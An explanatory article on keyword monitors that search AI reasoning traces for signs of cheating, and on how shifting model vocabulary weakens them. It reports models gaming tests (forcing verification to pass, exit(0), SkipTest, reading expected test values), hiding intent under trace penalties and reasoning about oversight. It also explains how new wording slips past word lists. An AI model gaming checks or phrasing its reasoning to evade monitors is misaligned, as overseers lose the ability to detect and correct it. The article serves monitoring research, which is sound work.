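# Keyword monitors and the changing vocabulary of AI reasoning traces

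## Reasoning traces and the monitors that search them for words

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working notes before it answers a question or takes an action. These notes, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Developers search them for signs that the model is cheating or deceiving, or that it suspects a test. The simplest search tool is a keyword monitor, or lexical monitor, a program that flags any trace containing a word on a list, such as "hack" or "evaluation". It works as long as the model uses the listed words the way it did when the list was written. But a model's wording can change during training, and a new version may write quite differently from the last.

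### How a model learns to write a trace

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how it trained such a model. It used a short template to instruct R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Fixed rules scored each attempt only on whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was inside its tags, with equal weight given to each. Researchers call this outcome-based reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the result and not on the wording of the reasoning.

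The arithmetic shows what that means for an odd word. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets an "advantage", which compares it with the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts use the tags correctly and four reach the right answer, each of those four gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the other twelve gets about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a trace that reaches the right answer using a strange word gets the same 1.7 as a trace in plain English. The update then makes the strange word a little more likely, along with everything else in the trace.

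One term in DeepSeek's formula indirectly restrains the wording by penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave that penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the reference changed along with the model.

Developers can make a model's training reward depend on the wording of its traces. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. This reward doesn't discourage odd English words, because they still count as English. In a later stage of R1's training, a reward model scored the trace and the answer together for harmlessness.

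OpenAI has a policy against grading traces in this way. Its paper *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. But OpenAI reports in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it mistakenly graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm to monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic had a similar accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about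 8% of traces to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The claim that reinforcement learning leaves the wording alone is therefore a fair description of what these two companies intend, but slightly less accurate for their released models.

### Checkpoints, versions and inherited style

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in its training. The public version is a checkpoint the developer chose to release, usually after several stages of training, and wording can change a good deal between two checkpoints of the same run. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection, merged their suggestions into a list of ten (including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check") and counted these words during R1-Zero's training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared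 occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Traces also grew longer, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, anyone who set an alarm threshold for "wait" at step 5,000 would have had to reset it at step 9,000.

Style also passes from one model to another through supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to imitate example texts, often written by an earlier model. DeepSeek took about 600,000 reasoning samples from a checkpoint that had finished its first stage of reinforcement learning, and trained its base model on them. It kept only samples with correct answers and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". Any verbal habits that survived this filter went into the next model. DeepSeek then used the same collection to train six smaller models built on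 Qwen and Llama, two model families from other companies. A reasoning dialect, meaning the recurring and unusual words and constructions of one family's traces, can therefore appear in a family that did not develop it.

### Why developers read traces at all

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies jointly argued for monitoring reasoning traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing.

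One reason is necessity. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, in which information moves from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each token. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. People can usually read the trace because the model learned its language from human writing. The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even on tasks they could do without notes.

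Developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless. If nobody grades the trace, it may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite traces in which models that exploited flaws in their tasks wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Lines like these plausibly gave people the idea of searching traces for words.

Proponents of the necessity argument acknowledge that it has limits. It implies that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, but the incriminating part may not. The argument also depends on the model's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, in its model GPT-6 Astra. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were alarmed mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI and take the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps.

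Test results mostly support having monitors read reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models that had received misleading hints, and found that a monitor that reads only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

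In at least one test, a monitor did worse with the reasoning trace than without it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies. The trace may have supplied a plausible excuse that the checking model accepted.

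### Keyword monitors, model-based monitors and probes

A keyword monitor compares a trace with a fixed list of words and phrases. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and shows exactly which word triggered it. An excuse in the trace doesn't stop it from flagging a listed word. But it ignores context, so it will flag "a quick hack to line up the buttons" and miss "the hidden tests never open this file, so hard-code the value", which its owner would want to see.

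A model-based monitor is a language model that reads the trace and judges whether it shows a given behaviour. OpenAI used one in its March 2025 work to catch models that subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up on hard problems. Such a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat even if the plan uses words that nobody thought to list. But it costs far more per trace and also makes mistakes, as the British simulation suggests.

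A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model rarely have, but it may catch cases that the text doesn't reveal. In the tests with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* proposes using probes for the 11.8% of cases that the models never acknowledged in writing.

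Developers often run a monitor that takes little compute first and one that takes more after it. In DeepSeek's public chat service, a program matches each user query against a keyword list and sends the conversations that match to a language model for review. The program checks only what users type, but the same design would work for reasoning traces. It would have the same weakness there, because the language model never reviews a conversation that doesn't match the list. OpenAI runs probes first. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript and decide whether a case needs human review.

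### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well any of these monitors does. Take an invented case of 100 traces, of which 10 show cheating.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cheating | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of traces with the behaviour that the monitor flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that show the behaviour, here 9 of 12, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of traces without the behaviour that the monitor flags, here 3 of 90, or 3.3%.

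A false-positive rate of 3.3% is enough to make most of a monitor's flags false when the behaviour it looks for is rare. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives a realistic rate for one such behaviour. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If that is the true rate, 100,000 conversations would contain 10 real cases. The invented monitor would find 9 of them and wrongly flag about 3,300 other conversations. Its precision would be below 0.3%, though its recall and false-positive rate would be unchanged. Precision measured on a test set rich in cheating is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

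### When the wording moves

Korbak and colleagues warned early that reasoning traces might not stay readable. Earlier training methods shaped a model's language almost entirely through text that people had written or rated. Outcome-based training doesn't rely on such text, and they wrote that it "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers devote much more computing power to it. They cited experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which language models drifted from legible English when rewarded only for outcomes.

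The paper also asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results, and OpenAI has since added such results to the system cards of o3 and several GPT-5 models. In December 2025, OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, although it listed random drift during training as a risk. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability was lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It said Astra had more control over its own trace and was less likely to put incriminating information there. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the decline to continue as models grow more capable, but they note that they measured imperfect proxies.

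OpenAI's monitorability evaluations use language models as monitors, and a language model can often work out an unfamiliar phrase from its surroundings. A keyword monitor only matches the words on its list, so it could stop working even if monitorability held steady on those evaluations.

In one task, the instructions forbade using code for intermediate calculations. A trace from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's model o3, before the safety training that preceded its release, includes this line about whether anyone would notice: "They can inspect vantage of conversation—they will know because I'm executing code". The word "vantage", one of several that recur in o3's traces, has no obvious meaning here, but a person can still follow the gist of the sentence. A monitor that searched for "hack", "cheat", "evaluation" and "graded" would find no match in it. A list that included "monitor"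 or "circumvent" would have caught the trace, because both words occur elsewhere in the same passage, so the result depends on which near-synonyms the monitor's author happened to include.

A keyword monitor uses a word list as a proxy for a behaviour. Its developers may have checked that the words and the behaviour go together, but only on the traces of one model. If the next version of the model in the invented case cheats just as often, in 10 traces of 100, but describes half of its cheating in new words, the monitor flags 4 of the 10 and the same 3 innocent traces. Recall drops from 90% to 40%, and the number of flags from 12 to 7. To anyone who tracks only the flags, this will look like progress, because the count would have fallen in the same way if the model had kept its old vocabulary and cheated less than half as often. A change in vocabulary can also add false positives. If the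 new version calls every quick fix a "hack", the monitor may flag 30 innocent traces instead of 3, and its precision falls to 23% even if it still catches 9 of the 10 cheats.

These figures are invented because measured ones are hard to find. Researchers have documented vocabulary changes in some detail, but they have seldom run the same keyword list on reasoning traces from successive versions of a model and counted what it missed.

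## Building a word list and testing what its words show

Developers seldom publish how they made a word list. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly complete account, though its system was built to save computing power, not to catch misbehaviour. The system had a small reasoning model do most of the work on a problem and called in a large one only when the small model seemed to need help. One of the three signals for this was a run of hesitation words in the small model's trace.

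### From traces to a working rule

The first step is to collect traces. Zhao and colleagues used 960 traces from two small models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, working on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. There were 30 problems that year, so the total is consistent with each model attempting each problem 16 times. The word list could include only phrases that appeared in these traces.

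Next, someone has to label the traces. Zhao and colleagues prompted a larger model, QwQ-32B, to pick out the steps that showed hesitation or stagnation. In the same paper, four large models disagreed widely when they scored the same traces for quality from 0 to 9. Their average scores ranged from 1.87 to 8.93, and QwQ-32B rejected 53.4% of the steps in its own solutions. Spotting hesitation is probably easier than judging whether a step is sound, but a builder should still check a sample of the labels by hand.

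The third step is to count n-grams, which are runs of one or more words. Zhao and colleagues took the most frequent ones as candidates. Frequency alone is a weak test, since hesitant steps in a geometry problem will also often contain "the triangle". It helps to keep only phrases that are more common in the labelled steps than in the rest.

Then a person reads the candidates in context. Zhao and colleagues kept the expressions that consistently conveyed hesitation, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "perhaps", "not sure", "let me reconsider" and "I think I made a mistake". They also kept "actually" and "could be", which are less certain signs of hesitation. For example, a solver who writes "x could be 3 or 5" may just be listing cases.

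The matching rule came next. Zhao and colleagues wrote a regular expression (a pattern that a program compares with text) that ignores capital letters. They set $h_s = 1$ if step $s$ contains at least one listed expression and $h_s = 0$ if it doesn't. The trigger fires when

$$h_s \cdot h_{s-1} \cdot h_{s-2} = 1,$$

that is, when three steps in a row contain a listed expression. The large model then writes the next step.

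The trigger requires matches in three steps in a row, which makes up for some of the doubtful entries on the list. If a fifth of all steps contained "could be" or "actually" for innocent reasons, scattered at random, only 0.8% of three-step runs would set off the trigger by accident.

In the main configuration, the trigger fired on 4.7% of steps. Accuracy on the contest problems was 29.6% with the trigger and 23.3% without it. This shows that the large model helped, but not how well the words detect hesitation, because handing over the same number of steps at random might also have raised accuracy.

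Measuring a word list's recall and false-positive rate requires many labelled traces that weren't used to make the list. If a rule flags none of 300 benign traces, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

### What the list's origin means for other models

Zhao and colleagues' list contains words that two small models use when they get stuck on contest mathematics. The labelling model, QwQ-32B, comes from the same developer as one of those two, so it may have been better at recognising hesitation in that family's traces than in another's.

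Zhao and colleagues also tested their system on other subjects. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the small model alone and 67.5% for the large one. On ARC, a set of science questions, it reached 94.8%, compared with 59.3% for the small model and 95.7% for the large one. These results are decent evidence that the whole system works beyond mathematics. But because all three signals were switched on and the small model was again DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, they provide little evidence about the word list itself and none about how it would perform on a third model.

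Another of the three signals fires when the small model is almost certain of nearly every token in a step. Zhao and colleagues set the required share of such tokens separately for each model, because 85% worked best for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 75% for Qwen3-0.6B. They used the same hesitation words for both models, but the difference in thresholds suggests that the best words may also vary by model. Anyone who borrows the list for another model should label some of that model's traces first and expect to lose some recall until then.

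### Words for misbehaviour

The line "Let's hack" comes from a March 2025 OpenAI post. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes an agent that had to repair a small code repository. The agent found that the tests checked only one function. It wrote that a real solution was hard and that it could "fudge" by making a verification function always return true.

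"Circumvent" also appears in the account of that trace, but there it is Baker and colleagues' word, not the agent's. Researchers describe cheating in their own vocabulary, which someone compiling a list can easily mistake for the agent's, so entries should come from raw traces rather than summaries.

OpenAI found these traces by prompting GPT-4o to act as a monitor, not by using a word list, so the quoted words are ones that happened to appear in traces GPT-4o had flagged. To judge whether "hack" belongs on a list, a builder would need to know what share of cheating traces and what share of honest traces contain it, and a few quotations can't show either.

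An example in OpenAI's post shows what such a list could miss. The agent planned to add a function that makes the test program skip every test, and wrote "This should skip all tests". The intent is plain, but the passage doesn't contain "hack", "fudge", "cheat" or "circumvent". Adding "skip" to the list would catch it, but would also flag honest traces in which an agent skips a header row or a blank line.

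Baker and colleagues used regular expressions to detect two tricks that their agent had found during training and that worked in nearly every task. One was to call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other was to raise a `SkipTest` exception, which made the testing framework skip tests. Once the team knew about both tricks, simple patterns could find them in the code. The team used those matches as the correct answers for measuring its language-model monitors. A monitor that saw the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of the cases, and one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

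Exact strings suit this job because the string is part of the cheat. An agent can describe its plan in any words, but it can't use the `SkipTest` trick without putting something like `SkipTest` in its code. However, the patterns were written after the tricks were discovered. Patterns for the first two tricks would miss the other cheats in the same run, which included writing empty stand-ins for functions, decompiling files that held the reference solution, and reading the expected values out of the test files.

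The words are now mostly of historical interest because they come from a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, and such wording can shift even within one training run. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a weaker agent and monitored it with an unchanged GPT-4o that read only the reasoning. The monitor's recall rose to nearly 100% during training because the agent described its cheating more openly. A word list made from the early traces of that run would have had fewer open statements about cheating to draw on than one made from the late traces.

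### What "wait" and "but" show about a model's reasoning

Researchers don't agree on what hesitation words indicate. DeepSeek's experts put "wait" on a list of words for reflection, and they treated reflection as a welcome development. Zhao and colleagues took the same word as a sign that a model is stuck. Two studies from 2026 tested what such words indicate. Both kept the model fixed, so a change of vocabulary between versions can't explain the results.

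Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked whether these words show that a model is still deciding on its answer. They used the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end. At each cut, they made the model give its final answer immediately and recorded its confidence.

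Confidence usually jumped at one sentence instead of climbing gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary, because the model's answer hardly changes after it. Depending on the dataset, the boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in gemma's traces and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. The rest of the trace often contained more checking and doubt.

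They then counted the sentences that had "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. They looked only at the openings because "but" in the middle of a sentence often serves only a grammatical purpose. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after the boundary. "Let's" was somewhat more common before it in two of the three models, but not in Qwen3-14B. No word shifted in the same direction in all three.

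A further test, on gpt-oss-20b, supports the idea that the boundary is real. Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in the model's traces on AIME 2025 problems by up to five. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The answer therefore depends much less on the text after the boundary, but still depends on it to some extent.

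A model that has settled on an answer can still check it, and "wait" may correctly mark that check. But a monitor can't infer from the word that the answer is still open. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the mathematics, logic and science questions in the study. Scalena and colleagues note that an agent working with tools over a long period may have no single moment of commitment.

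### Reflection without reflection words

In the other study, *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) instead stopped models from writing the words to see whether the reflection stopped too. They used two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Their list of about 30 words included "wait", "hmm", "oops" and "alternatively", but also "I", "we", "let" and "using", which occur in almost any worked solution.

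They tried two ways of suppressing the words. The first was a prompt instruction to write formally and avoid them. The second was a direct block, which set the next token's probability to zero whenever that token would have completed a banned word. The table gives first-attempt accuracy, in percent, without suppression and with the direct block.

| Benchmark | 1.5B, normal | 1.5B, blocked | 7B, normal | 7B, blocked |
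|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Accuracy rose in five of the eight cases and fell in three. As a control, Yu and colleagues blocked random words, or ordinary words of similar frequency. In all eight cases, accuracy was lower with these words blocked than with the reflection words blocked. The models evidently relied less on the reflection words than on ordinary ones. However, some of the gains may have come from the 4,096-token limit on responses, since a model that used fewer words on reflection was more likely to finish.

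Yu and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether each response still contained any checking or reconsidering. On the arithmetic benchmark, almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses remained reflective when the words were blocked. In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem. A monitor that searched for "wait" and "hmm" would have missed this.

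The prompt instruction had less predictable effects. It removed much of the 7B model's visible reflection on the arithmetic benchmark, but on MMLU-Pro the instruction to avoid "wait" could make the word more frequent. Developers who prompt a model to avoid certain words should count those words afterwards.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased and that both models belong to the same family. Their result is still direct evidence that a reflection word can disappear while the behaviour continues, but it doesn't show how often this happens with words for cheating.

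Developers can also produce such a change through training data. Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, used a language model to rewrite reasoning traces, replacing "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" with statements such as "I'm checking..." or "I'm correcting myself...". They told it to keep every calculation, dead end and correction in its original order. They then used the rewritten traces as part of the training signal for two Qwen3 models, solely to improve results in mathematics. A model that picked up that style could correct itself just as often without using any of the words on a hesitation list.

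Training can also make a marker word more common. In *SmartThinker*, He, Liu and Ling (2025) trained models to reason more briefly by penalising long steps that contribute little. They treated "but" and "however" as signs of checking, and on hard questions they eased the penalty for steps that contained either word. This protects real checks, but it could also train a model to write "but" in steps that check nothing. Anyone building a monitor should find out whether the model's developer used any of the listed words this way in training.

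### Stems, exact words and phrases

A regular expression can match an exact word or a stem. The stem "hack" also matches "hacks", "hacked" and "hacking", which raises recall. But it matches "hackathon" too, and "shack" unless the pattern is limited to the start of a word. The stem "eval" matches "evaluation", but also "evaluate the integral" and `eval`, a built-in Python function.

Exact phrases, by contrast, match too little. "Let's hack" is rarely innocent in a coding task, but the pattern misses "let us hack" and "we could hack this". It can also miss "Let's hack" if the trace has a curly apostrophe and the pattern has a straight one. A sensible compromise is to match distinctive words by their stems and common words only as part of exact phrases. It is also sensible to test each entry separately on honest traces, because one bad entry can cause most of a list's false alarms and an overall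 false-positive rate won't identify it.

A word's position in the sentence can also help. Scalena and colleagues look only at the first three words of a sentence, which is easy to copy for words such as "but" and "actually". For words about cheating, this would probably lower recall too much, since "hack" can come anywhere in a sentence.

### How trace length affects the number of hits

The simplest rule flags a trace if it contains any listed word at all. This rule becomes less useful as traces get longer. Suppose a model uses some listed word harmlessly, on average once per 10,000 tokens, at random places. The chance that a trace of $n$ tokens contains it at least once is

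$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n/10{,}000}.$$

If a word occurs at random about once every 10,000 tokens, it has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in a trace of 1,000 tokens and an 86% chance in one of 20,000. If a new version of the model reasons for longer, the monitor will therefore flag far more traces, even though neither the vocabulary nor the behaviour has changed. A longer word list has the same effect. With 20 such words, 86% of the 1,000-token traces would contain at least one.

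Real words tend to cluster, because a model that has used an odd word once is likely to use it again in the same trace. At the same average frequency, clustering leaves more traces with no hit, so the true shares would be somewhat lower than these, though they would still rise with length.

The obvious correction is to divide the number of hits by the length of the trace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, where they compared right and wrong answers from two of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models. Responses normally contained between 5 and 30 marker words. Wrong answers tended to be longer, which alone would have raised their raw counts. But even after the correction, hedges such as "perhaps" and thinking markers such as "wait" were denser in wrong answers than in right answers to the same question, so length accounted for only part of the difference.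 Wang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on these frequencies.

However, a rate dilutes rare events. A single "let's hack" in 20,000 tokens gives a rate of 0.5 per 10,000, half the harmless rate in the example above. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, one harmless hit gives a rate of 10 per 10,000. A fixed limit on the rate would therefore tend to miss short admissions in long traces and raise false alarms on short traces.

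A better method is to ask how many hits would be surprising in a trace of that length. The table is for the same harmless word, again assumed to occur at random. The third column gives the smallest number of hits that fewer than 2% of innocent traces would reach.

| Trace length in tokens | Innocent traces with at least one hit | Hits needed for an alarm | Innocent traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
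| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 3 | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 6 | 1.7% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 11 | 1.4% |

Because of clustering, a builder should set the limits from counts in honest traces rather than from the formula. The method suits common words, for which only an unusual number of hits is informative. For a phrase that honest traces almost never contain, such as "let's hack", flagging every occurrence is better, although longer traces will produce more false alarms.

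## Finding words whose frequency has changed

A developer who has set alarm limits for one version of a model needs to know whether the next version uses the same words as often. Simple counting can reveal frequency drift, a change between checkpoints or versions in how often a model uses a word. But counting requires the raw traces, and OpenAI normally shows users summaries, which may replace an odd word with an ordinary one. Outsiders can therefore use the method mainly on open-weight models.

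### Running both versions on the same prompts

The developer first gives both versions the same prompts, with the same system instructions, tools, token limit and number of attempts. If only the new version answered chemistry questions, for example, "enolate" would look like a new verbal habit.

Matching the prompts matters even for words unrelated to the subject. Suppose a model writes some odd word 2,000 times per million words on science questions and 200 times per million on safety tests. If science questions supply 20% of the old version's text and 80% of the new version's, with safety tests supplying the rest, the word's overall rate rises from 560 to 1,640 per million, even though its rate on each kind of task hasn't changed.

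The developer then counts each word. Words are a safer unit than tokens, because a new version may divide the same text into tokens differently. A word that occurs $c$ times in $N$ words has a rate of $10^6 \cdot c/N$ per million. The log ratio compares the rates in an old version A and a new version B:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{(c_B + 0.5)/N_B}{(c_A + 0.5)/N_A}$$

A value of 1 means the rate has doubled, 3 that it is eight times as high, and −1 that it has halved. Adding 0.5 to each count, called smoothing, avoids dividing by zero when version A never used the word, but the result depends on the amount added. If B used a word 40 times and A never did, in equal amounts of text, $L$ is 6.3 with 0.5 added and 8.6 with 0.1 added. Such a word is new and fairly common, but the exact multiple means little. Requiring at least 20 uses in one of the versions keeps most typing errors and one-off names off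 the list.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) similarly compared scientific abstracts from 2020 and 2024. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words and "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19, which makes $L$ about 6.1 and 3.3. "Delves" has a much larger ratio, but "underscores" gained more uses, about 41 per million against 14. The ratio is better for spotting a new habit, but the gain is better for predicting false alarms because it shows how many extra matches a monitor would produce.

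Forms of the same word can also change in frequency by different amounts. "Delves" became 68 times as common in those abstracts, but "delve" became only about 15 times as common, so it helps to count each form separately and then all forms together.

### Counting traces as well as uses

In the following invented example, both versions answered the same 200 prompts once. Version A wrote 1 million words and version B wrote 2 million. Rates are per million words.

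| Word | Uses, A | Uses, B | Rate, A | Rate, B | $L$ | Traces with the word, A | Traces with the word, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 0.0 | 188 | 193 |
| hack | 60 | 24 | 60 | 12 | −2.3 | 40 | 18 |
| ledger | 4 | 120 | 4 | 60 | 3.7 | 4 | 85 |
| lantern | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 8.6 | 0 | 1 |

B uses "check" twice as many times only because it wrote twice as much. "Lantern" has the highest log ratio, but all 400 uses come from one trace, in which the model fell into a degenerate loop, repeating the same words with no visible function. "Ledger" reflects a real change of habit, since it appears in 85 of the 200 traces. If "hack" is on the monitor's list, its decline is the most urgent finding, because we can't tell from the counts whether B cheats less or has only changed its wording.

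Loops of this kind do occur. A user asked OpenAI's model o3 to think about a string of odd words from its own traces until it had worked out what they meant. Partway through, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. The phrase contained "overshadow" twice, so the loop added 28 uses to the count, as many as 28 traces with one use each. The user's prompt also contained the word, which is another reason to give both versions identical prompts.

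Linguists who count words on web pages have the same problem. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) calls it a frequency burst. Programming manuals that repeated the word "library" had inflated its count in one large collection of web pages. The remedy was Winsorisation, which lowers a word's count only in the documents where that count is extreme. This reduced the total for "library" by 26%, from 375,084 to 277,385.

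A simple version for traces counts at most five uses of a word per trace. In the invented example, this reduces the count for "lantern" from 400 to 5 and its $L$ from 8.6 to 2.5. "Ledger" would then probably rank first, because its 120 uses are spread over 85 traces.

The frequencies of some words will still differ by chance. To see how large $L$ can get when nothing has changed, the developer can run version A twice on the same prompts and compare the two sets of traces. Only words whose $L$ is clearly above this level are worth examining further.

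### Comparing o3 with ordinary web text

Comparing two versions can't reveal words that both overuse to the same degree. If both overuse "illusions" equally, $L$ is close to zero. Comparing the traces with ordinary web text will reveal the word, but on its own this also picks out technical terms such as "enolate", because few web pages discuss organic chemistry. The best candidates for a reasoning dialect are words that are rare on the web but common in traces on many unrelated tasks.

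OpenAI's researchers found the odd words in o3's traces by comparing word frequencies with those in web text and looking for extreme outliers, according to a footnote in OpenAI's March 2026 post on metagaming. The method comes from an earlier paper on scheming by Schoen and colleagues. The web text dates from 2017, which is an advantage because more recent text could already contain a good deal of writing by language models, and words that models overuse would then look more normal than they are.

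The post names "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" as words of this kind. "Marinade", "vantage" and "parted" also recur in o3's traces. Sometimes a reader can guess the meaning. In one trace, o3 wrote that using code "is parted of conversation", where "parted" seems to stand for "part". Other passages offer few clues to their meaning. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one that runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats several odd words more than ten times.

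In an online discussion in 2026, one participant cited figures from the scheming paper in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's traces as in web text. How common that makes the word in the traces depends on its rate in web text. If it made up one in five million words on the web, a rate 60,000 times as high would be about one word in 83. The ratio also doesn't show how many traces contained the word, and a few long loops could account for much of the increase.

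According to the same participant, the odd words were more common on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in the tests for scheming. A monitor that flagged "overshadow" would therefore probably raise most of its alarms on science questions, where there was no scheming to detect.

The dialect can also make words that look like good warning signs unreliable. Another participant quoted an o3 trace on a chemistry question in which the model wrote "we can circumvent by disclaim" while trying to choose an answer, though it had no rule or safeguard to get around. A monitor searching for "circumvent" would have caught the o3 trace about forbidden code, but it would have raised a false alarm here. One example can't show how common such false alarms are.

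Comparing the traces with web text works best for words that are rare on the web. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find terms such as "watchers", which had taken on a special meaning in the traces.

### The same words in later OpenAI models

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published excerpts from the traces of two later models. In its report on GPT-5, METR noted many uses of "marinade" and said it couldn't determine the intended meaning. In one excerpt, GPT-5 wrote a reminder to "ensure marinade" and then named the model that its program had to call. "Illusions" and "overshadow" also appear in the GPT-5 excerpts.

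A word count that removes punctuation first would also miss some features of GPT-5's traces. The model sometimes wrote a pair of quotation marks where a reader would expect a word, such as after "the illusions of" at the end of a sentence, and elsewhere it wrote long rows of dots. A developer should therefore also compare how often each version uses punctuation marks and blank spaces.

In November 2025, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found several instances of what it calls "non-standard language", similar to GPT-5's. In one excerpt, the model wrote that some programs might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR reported limited evidence that such language was less frequent than in GPT-5, but the sample was too small for it to be confident.

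The prompts were also only partly comparable. Thirty of the 81 transcripts came from scenarios that tested whether the model would resort to blackmail, leaking or letting someone die. METR had run GPT-5 on the same scenarios, but without access to its reasoning, so it had no GPT-5 traces to compare with these 30.

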